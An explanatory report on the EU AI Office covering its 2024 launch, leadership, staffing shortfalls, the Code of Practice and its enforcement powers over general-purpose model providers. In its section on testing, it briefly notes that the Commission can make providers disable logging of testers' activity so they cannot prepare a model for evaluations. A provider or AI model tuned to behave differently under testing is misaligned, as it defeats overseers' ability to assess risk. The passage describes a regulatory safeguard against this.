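# The EU AI Office: its launch, its staffing and its first enforcement of the AI Act

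## What is the EU AI Office, and how was it set up?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that carries out the Commission's tasks under the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but the Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which are the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. GPAI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, can do many tasks and go into many products. The Office is a directorate inside a Commission department, not a separate legal entity. It opened on 16 June 2024, about six weeks before the Act came into force.

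### What the Act requires of model providers

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives every GPAI provider four main duties. It must keep technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give documentation to companies that build products on the model, so they understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' notices reserving their works. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using the AI Office's template.

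Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers are exempt from the documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces) public. They must still meet the copyright policy and summary requirements.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose AI (GPAI) if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, so most firms that build on existing models have no GPAI duties.

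Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts.

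A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. The provider may argue that its model, despite the compute used to train it, does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

Compute is a crude measure because it tracks the effort put into a model but only loosely tracks the model's ability. However, a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

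Providers in the upper class must do four further things, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

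These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Openly released models are not exempt from the rules on these risks.

Providers evaluate their own models, and the Office has to judge whether they did so properly. It therefore needs staff who could have run the tests themselves.

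### From decision to launch

The European Commission set up the AI Office before the AI Act became law. Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023. The Commission then adopted the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), signed by Commissioner Thierry Breton. The decision took effect on 21 February, while the Act was still awaiting formal adoption. The Commission said it acted early so that preparation could start as soon as possible.

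The new body's degree of autonomy was not settled until late. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, which drew on a draft obtained by the news site Euractiv, described an office with a separate budget line and reported that discussions continued about whether it would have its own political objectives. The more modest final decision put the Office inside DG CNECT, the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, and under that department's annual management plan.

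The Office received no new money. Its officials were to come from DG CNECT's existing staff. The Commission would pay the Office's other staff by shifting administrative funds within the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and would cover the Office's operating costs from the AI part of the same programme.

National governments were uneasy about this within days. Kroet (2024) reported their concerns in the Euronews article *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, citing the minutes of a meeting between the Commission and diplomats. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute the programme's money, which the EU had meant for projects in fields such as cybersecurity and supercomputing. They also wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied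 that the EU's 2021–2027 budget had no additional money for the Office. It said the Office would need about 100 people, 20 transferred from within the Commission and 80 recruited from elsewhere. France was worried about the timing, because the EU had no final deal on the rulebook that the Office was to enforce.

The French concern lapsed when the Act passed. The concern about staff was harder to resolve, because the Commission had answered it with a staffing number and a plan to recruit, but no extra budget for either.

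The Commission named a head of the AI Office earlier than officials had suggested. In the week of 21 May 2024, EU officials were still telling Euronews that a name might emerge only after the summer. Kroet reported in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* that the names in circulation included Lucilla Sioli, a Commission director, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who had led its work on the Act. On 29 May the Commission announced that Sioli had the job and that the new structure would take effect on 16 June.

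Sioli was the continuity candidate. She has doctorates in economics from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan and has been a Commission civil servant since 1997, according to her official biography, IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*. She was Director for AI and Digital Industry when she was appointed. The Office was a "restructuring of an existing unit", according to Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) identified the predecessor as Department A of DG CNECT. The Commission had therefore renamed a directorate that already worked on AI and given it a law to enforce. It planned to enlarge the directorate to 140 people, about 80 of whom it had yet to hire.

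The directorate had five units at the start. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) named the first heads:

| Unit | First head |
|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Kilian Gross |
| AI Safety | vacant |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Cécile Huet |
| AI for Societal Good | Martin Bailey |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Małgorzata Nikowska |

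Gross, who had been in charge of AI policy at DG CNECT, got the unit that Table.Media called the most important. According to Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), it coordinates the application of the Act and contributes to investigations and sanctions, while the AI Safety unit looks for systemic risks in models and ways to reduce them. The Office also had posts for two advisers, one for international affairs and one for science. The science post was also vacant, so both of the senior technical jobs were empty on opening day. Within a year the Office had added a sixth unit, for AI in health and life sciences.

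### Its place in the Commission

The AI Office has almost no legal existence separate from the Commission. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. Under its founding decision, the Office investigates possible infringements and helps prepare Commission decisions. The Commission makes the decisions, including those on fines.

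The Office's heads of unit report to Sioli, who reports to the management of DG CNECT. DG CNECT reports to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, who answers for the Office in the European Parliament. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on* reported that she answered a question from the Polish member Piotr Müller about how many officials were working on advanced models.

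Placing the Office within DG CNECT avoided the need for a new agency, which would have required its own law, budget and premises, and probably taken years to set up. It also put the Office in a department that helps enforce the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for large online platforms, which cover several of the same companies. The founding decision requires the Office to coordinate its supervision with that work.

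Being part of the Commission limits the Office's independence. The Office follows the Commission's internal processes, and no clause of the founding decision insulates its investigations from a commissioner's other concerns, such as European competitiveness or relations with Washington. The Office also does not control its own resources. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put its budget at €46.5 million, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

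### One body to promote AI and to police it

The Office promotes AI as well as enforcing the AI Act. Its founding decision gives it the task of supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contributing to the EU's competitiveness and growth. Sioli is responsible for implementing the Act, and she also coordinates the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy, two Commission programmes for building up Europe's AI industry and getting its businesses to use AI. Judging by their names and tasks, only two of the Office's six units, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, are mainly supervisory.

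Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, in their 2024 essay *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, questioned whether one organisation should handle innovation, safety and regulation, because these aims often conflict. The essay is mostly about whom to hire as scientific adviser, and the objection follows from that. If the Commission's internal rules kept outside scientists from the job, they argued, the Office might have to confine itself to regulation. A new institution could then promote innovation. This would be a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had proposed that July.

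They gave no example of the conflict, but it could arise if a director whose programmes depend on European firms adopting the best available models had to advise taking one of those models off the market.

The Commission sees promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks as a single task, which its founding decision called a "twin objective". It said that building up expertise serves both aims, because officials need to understand what advanced models can do whether they are supporting development or enforcing rules. The European Commission's *European AI Office*, which describes the Office's mission, adds that the Office's work on the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights while giving businesses legal certainty. On this view, good supervision also promotes AI, because people and companies take it up more readily when they trust it.

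That argument is persuasive for guidance, templates and advice, which make up most of the Office's daily work. It is much less persuasive for the rare case in which the Office has to slow down or block a popular product. The two aims then conflict, and the officials who weigh them work in one hierarchy, out of public view.

### The timetable

The Act applies in stages, which the European Commission sets out in its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the original dates for high-risk systems (AI in sensitive uses or built into regulated products).

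| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed sensitive uses |
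| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

For a full year, GPAI providers had legal duties but the Commission could not punish a breach, and a voluntary document filled the gap.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad. Providers must use "state of the art" evaluations and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity, but the Act does not specify what those terms require in practice. The Code of Practice turns them into specific measures. Signing the Code is optional, and a provider that adheres to it can cite it as evidence of compliance. A provider that does not must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

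The AI Office organised the drafting of the code of practice, and independent experts wrote it. A public consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission. Four working groups began in October 2024. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk: identifying and assessing it, reducing it by technical means, and reducing it through company governance. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the chairs presented a first draft on 14 November. The Commission counted 354 written responses to it. A second draft followed on 19 December.

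The third draft of the code came out on 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including developers, academics, civil society groups and governments.

The Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 passed without a Code, the European Parliament's research service noted (EPRS, 2025). Publishers, large technology companies and the US Mission to the EU had all criticised the drafts, according to *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025). *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July* (Newman, 2025) attributed the delay to the work of aligning the Code with the Commission's guidelines and to an effort to win the support of major AI companies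 while the US government was applying pressure. The second cause is more revealing, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers stay out. That gave them leverage over its timing and perhaps its content.

Google, Meta, the French developer Mistral, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and several EU governments called for the EU to postpone implementing the Act, partly because the Code was still missing, according to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025). The Commission kept to its date for the GPAI duties. It received the final text of the Code, written by 13 experts, on 10 July, 23 days before those duties began, according to its announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

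The finished Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. Most of the large Western developers signed all three. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the Chinese developers of widely used open models, are not among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

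Until August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them towards full compliance.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the scope of the Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also agreed with the European companies that feared it would hold back AI development on the continent. Meta still had to meet all its duties under the Act, but it would have to make its own case to the AI Office and could expect more inspections than the companies that had signed.

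## Why were posts at the AI Office hard to fill?

The AI Office's two senior technical posts stayed vacant long after it opened in June 2024. The AI Safety unit, which evaluates models, got a head after 18 months, and the Lead Scientific Adviser's post stayed empty for about two years. But the Office grew from about 85 people in December 2024 to 145 in July 2026, so a general difficulty in recruiting can't explain the vacancies.

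### The head of AI Safety

Three days before the Office opened, Table.Media (2024) relayed a report by the French outlet Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache would lead the safety unit. His name had also circulated for Sioli's job, and during the negotiations on the Act he had pressed hard for an AI agency or office at European level. He was never appointed. On 17 June Agence Europe reported that the unit's head was unlikely to be named before the summer.

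Lucilla Sioli was still director on 28 August 2025, when CSIS, a Washington think tank, hosted her for the interview *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025). She still had no head of AI Safety, and the duties of GPAI providers had begun that month.

Matthieu Delescluse was appointed the Office's head of AI safety on 19 December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Bertuzzi added that a recent departure would bring further changes in the Office's leadership.

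Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy. By contrast, the US AI Safety Institute picked the AI researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within months of its founding, as Petropoulos and Reddel pointed out. A policy specialist is a defensible choice to run a team inside the Commission, provided that somebody else leads on the science. Part of that scientific role fell to Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the rest to an adviser the Office did not yet have. A CPDP conference biography, *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, gives Grosse-Holz's title at the Office as Lead of AI Safety.

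### The Lead Scientific Adviser

The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser among existing EU staff, as MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported. Petropoulos and Reddel thought this was a mistake. They argued that the adviser would influence whom the Office hired, and that the Office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. They also doubted that the EU institutions employed anyone suitable, because such a person could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading AI company.

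The Commission found no suitable candidate for lead scientific adviser inside the institutions and extended the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) summarised the external vacancy, which closed on 13 December 2024. Applicants needed EU citizenship, a degree, two EU languages and at least 15 years of professional experience. The basic salary was about €13,500 to €15,000 a month.

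Five months later, the Commission was still choosing a lead scientific advisor despite "dozens of applications", according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission told Kroet that it would prefer a European. It had reason to be careful, because in 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a political backlash joined by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

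The Commission appointed Alessandro Abate. His new role became public in summer 2026, about 19 months after applications closed. He is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford, according to the university's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Researchers in his field develop ways to check that systems whose behaviour is partly random, such as autonomous machines, do what they should. He had already joined the Scientific Panel as an expert for Italy, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Abate is the kind of outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for, although he comes from a university rather than a company that builds the most advanced models.

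The delay mattered because the adviser's job, according to the vacancy notice, was to ensure scientific rigour in all the Office's work on general-purpose AI, above all in testing. The Office had neither a scientific adviser nor a head of AI Safety while outside experts wrote the entire Code of Practice, including its chapter on systemic risk.

### How many people work at the Office

Most public headcounts come from the Commission. *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, a summary by the law firm Soulier Avocats, gives the Commission's original staffing target, and *The European AI Office*, on the EU's data portal data.europa.eu, gives a count after one year. One set of figures for 2026 comes from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who gave it to the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The other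 comes from a Commission official who gave it to Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The lowest count comes from a critic, the German MEP Axel Voss, who helped negotiate the Act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*).

| Date | Staff | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | more than 140 (planned) | Commission, via Soulier Avocats |
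| December 2024 | about 85 | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | data.europa.eu |
| September 2025 | more than 125 | Transformer |
| About June 2026 | more than 140, with over 40 in AI Safety | Virkkunen, via Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145, with 38 in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance | Commission official, via Soares |

The Office reached its original staffing target late. In May 2025 it planned to have 140 people by the end of that year, according to Kroet. By September it had 125 and aimed to add 35, for a total of about 160. Ten months later it had 145. Departures account for some of the shortfall. Transformer found at least two people who had left for UK AISI during 2025.

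Reports differ on how many people work on enforcement because they count different units. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that "only about 35 people" did this work, which is close to the size of the Regulation and Compliance unit. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted both units, for a total of 71.

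The combined figure is the most useful, since a case needs both lawyers and people who can test a model. It is still somewhat too high because the Regulation and Compliance unit also has other tasks. In a vacancy notice for the unit, the European Commission (2025) listed several, including support for technical standards, international outreach and the administration of the whole Office's staff and money.

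Voss called for over 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025, the size that Virkkunen had promised for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act. He also complained that the Commission had promised in December 2023 to add 80 staff for the AI Act, but then appeared to spread them across the Office, including units with other work. By his count, only about 30 of the 85 people at the Office in late 2024 were working on the Act.

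In July 2026 the two units had a little over a third of the 200 staff he had asked for. Slow hiring explains only a small part of that gap, because the Commission never planned for that many people in those units.

### Why hiring was slow

Pay is the most common explanation. In 2025 the Office advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay very little tax on them. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, added that rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more to people from the private sector.

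The AI Office pays less than leading developers, which must rule out many people who could work for them. Pay is a weaker explanation for the difficulty of filling the adviser's post, which paid about €160,000 to €180,000 a year before allowances. The Commission still had applicants, though the pay may have lowered their quality.

Slow hiring procedures are the best-documented reason. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies and helps fund Transformer's publisher. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for contract staff published in July, requires applicants to fill in a form and also register with EPSO, the EU's staff selection office. When a post falls vacant, the Commission searches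 its database for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. Those hired get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years, whereas a company may offer an engineer a permanent job.

The citizenship rule further limits the pool of candidates. Both the adviser's vacancy and the 2026 call required EU nationality, which excludes most British and American researchers. The Commission has said that EU institutions may employ other nationals under certain conditions, but after the Scott Morton affair it had a political reason to avoid using that exception for a senior post.

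There is less evidence that the Office delayed hiring to get a balance of nationalities. Transformer reported that pressure to represent all 27 member states had slowed hiring. Baneth doubted that any formal requirement existed and thought an "implicit political desire" for a mix was much more likely. Neither identified a candidate who had been turned down for this reason.

The remaining explanations concern a shortage of specialists. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is "very small". She said many of these experts move to the United States for higher pay or settle in European centres such as London, Paris or Amsterdam instead of Brussels. In its budget proposal for 2028–2034, the Commission said that it too was short of IT specialists, including in AI, and that earlier staff cuts of 5% had limited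 its ability to act, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*.

Europe has scientists willing to help with the Act. The Scientific Panel has 60 experts, about a sixth of them from ELLIS. But serving on an advisory panel is a much smaller commitment than a full-time job in Brussels. The shortage is probably mainly of people who have the right skills and would also accept the Office's pay, contracts and location, so these explanations are hard to separate.

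### The specialists who did join

The Office had empty senior posts, but it recruited better at working level. Its first call, in March 2024, sought research scientists, software engineers and hardware specialists with proven experience in AI, ERA Portal Austria (2024) reported. That round and another in July brought in 27 technology specialists, according to Transformer. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the first person to join the AI Safety unit. Another recruit, Simon Möller, came from Google.

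Governments also lent staff to the Office. Luca Massarelli, an AI and cybersecurity specialist with a background in research and national cyber defence, is on secondment there, according to his European Internet Forum *Speaker profile*. By mid-2026, most of the AI Safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Virkkunen told the Parliament.

These hires show that some good technical people will work for the Commission for a fraction of what industry pays. The obstacles appear to have limited how many came and how quickly. They most affected the two senior posts, where the Commission had few candidates and more political reasons to be cautious.

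### The comparison with the United Kingdom

Critics often compared the Office with UK AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government. UK AISI had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The AI Office, which had to enforce the AI Act, had about half as many people in September.

UK AISI avoided most of the obstacles described above. It could pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up inside government. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, which shows that a public body can attract such people. It is unclear which of these freedoms mattered most, because UK AISI had all of them at once,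 along with more money and a base in a country with a large AI industry.

The total headcounts of the AI Office and UK AISI are a poor basis for comparison. UK AISI studies advanced AI and has no regulatory powers, so it needs no lawyers to build cases against companies and does nothing like the work of the AI Office's Regulation and Compliance unit. Most of the AI Office's units promote research, innovation or the use of AI, and their staff do not test models. The AI Safety unit, with about 40 people, is the closest match to UK AISI. The gap in testing capacity is therefore wider than the gap in total headcount.

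### The posts planned for 2027

In July 2026 the Commission advertised about 40 contract jobs, to be filled during 2027 in the two units that enforce the Act. It was looking for technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and people to run day-to-day supervision. Applications closed on 8 September.

The figure of 38 new staff in news reports from the same weeks comes from the AI Omnibus, which also gave the Office more to supervise, including many AI systems whose provider also develops the underlying model. In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office wanted 53 more people for these tasks. According to the financial statement attached to the Commission's proposal, which the Council of the EU published, 15 would move from other work and 38 would be new.

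The 38 posts and the 40 posts are very probably mostly the same. Both sets are temporary enforcement posts, mainly or entirely for contract staff, and both depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Adding them would give a total of nearly 80 recruits, which no official document promises.

If the extra tasks take up the new staff's time, the people who supervise GPAI models will also get little relief. The financial statement described existing staff levels as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision".

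The plan is already behind schedule. The same statement included money for the additional staff to work for six months of 2026, but in late July the posts were still a proposal. The Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) was therefore premature in describing the Office as "now expanding" by 38 people.

The Commission intended to pay the new staff from the Digital Europe Programme, and it warned applicants that it might adjust, postpone or stop the recruitment once it knew the outcome of the talks on the 2027 budget. It had presented its draft budget in June 2026, and the Parliament and the Council had until the end of the year to adopt it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*. In September the member states proposed cutting €55 million from the draft's allocation for the programme,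 according to the Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026). The cut would not necessarily affect the AI Office.

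## Can the AI Office supervise the developers of general-purpose models?

The AI Office gained strong legal powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, and the Commission can have the model withdrawn and fine the provider. It is less certain that the Office can use these powers well, because its two enforcement units have about 70 people in total, the AI Omnibus has given them more to supervise, and much of what they know about a model comes from the company that built it.

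### Requests for information

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation the Act obliges the provider to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to make a request when the panel needs information for its work.

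The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office began holding these dialogues in August 2025. Providers now know that a formal request may follow, so the powers probably affect the dialogues even when the Office doesn't use them.

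### Testing a model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Office evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

The article mentions access to source code and access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go much further. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, the means to inspect and modify the system's state during a test, and as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity, which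 makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and prepare a model for them.

Using this access takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. The rules help with the computing power by letting the Commission specify how fast and responsive the provider's access must be. That should allow the Office to run many tests on the provider's machines.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, draw on a standing list or hire evaluators under the EU's financial rules. To assess their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it probably shrinks the pool of candidates, since many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked with the companies that build them.

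### Corrective measures

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and EU representatives;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

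The Commission cannot legally use the second measure unless the Office can run a convincing evaluation. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, but the Commission would struggle to defend its decision in court if it removed a popular model without test results.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue with the Office. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

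The procedural rules let the Commission impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission had no authority to create them.

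### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information, refuses access to a model or does not carry out a requested measure. Article 101 of the Act caps the fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
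|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |

The fixed amount applies to firms with a turnover below €500 million. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15% of turnover, five times the maximum share for the largest companies. Actual fines may be far lower, because the Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement and take account of commitments under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

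The 7% ceiling given in some accounts, including Transformer's article on the Office's hiring, applies to the Act's prohibited practices. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, gives the maximum fine for these as 7% of turnover or €35 million. The Office can apply this higher ceiling to a prohibited practice by an AI system it supervises, but not to a breach of the rules for GPAI models.

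The AI Office generally cannot act on models released before August 2025 until August 2027, so the law firm Wilson Sonsini advised companies to work out which of their models the Office could already act on.

### Time limits and access to the evidence

The Commission has written two sets of procedural rules that are easy to confuse. It sought comments on the set for GPAI providers in March and April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted that set on 20 July, and the rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

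The October draft covers AI systems under the Office's direct supervision. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that the Commission opened it for comment on 12 October, would take feedback until 9 November and planned to adopt it in the last quarter of the year. The two sets of rules are similar, and both allow five years to impose a fine, with a cap of ten years if investigators keep restarting the clock.

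Under the adopted rules, the five-year period for imposing a fine runs from the day of the conduct, or from the day it stops if it continues. The period restarts when the Commission requests information or model access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. If a provider sends a misleading answer in March 2027, the Commission has until March 2032 to fine it. A new request about the matter in March 2030 would move the deadline to March 2035. Further requests could extend it to March 2037, but no later unless a court case suspends the period. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

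These limits suit an office with few staff, because a single letter can keep a case open. They also allow a case to outlast the model it concerns.

A provider can see the Commission's evidence only after it has received preliminary findings. It then gets the documents cited in those findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not share it with the provider. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. CMS noted the combination of broad access powers for the Commission and "tightly structured defence rights" for companies.

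### The workload

The Office has "well over 100 responsibilities", according to Transformer, which gave examples but not a full list. The number is a poor measure of the Office's workload, because publishing a template once takes far less work than supervising a company for years.

The AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay gives the Office only limited relief, because national authorities do much of the work on high-risk systems under what *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a "hybrid enforcement model". The Commission still has to prepare for the new dates. By September 2027 it must publish guidelines on AI in regulated products and guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their release, and adopt legislation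 to remove overlaps with product-safety law.

The Omnibus also made the Office the sole supervisor of two categories of AI systems. The first covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying GPAI model. An example is a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. Exceptions to this category include AI in regulated products and some systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The second category covers AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers, such as YouTube, Instagram and Google Search.

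This brings new routine work. The Office must receive reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems in these groups. When a national authority asks it to act against a system, the Office has four months to say whether it will. It is also responsible for checks on some high-risk systems before they reach the market, although outside testing bodies will carry them out and providers will pay for them.

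The Office has stronger investigative powers over these systems than over models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company complies. For models, Articles 91 to 93 give it no right to inspect premises.

### Money, experts and informants

Transformer compared the Office's €46.5 million budget with the £100 million that UK AISI started with. It did not say which period the Office's figure covers or whether it includes salaries, so the comparison suggests a large gap but doesn't show its exact size.

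The Omnibus added a promise of "adequate resources" for the Office, though it made this subject to the EU's normal budget procedure and attached no sum. Its preamble calls for enough "permanent personnel" with technical expertise, but the posts the Commission advertised for 2027 are temporary. When the Office finds that an AI system it supervises is in breach of the rules, it may charge the company the full cost of the supervision. Fines on these systems go to the general EU budget.

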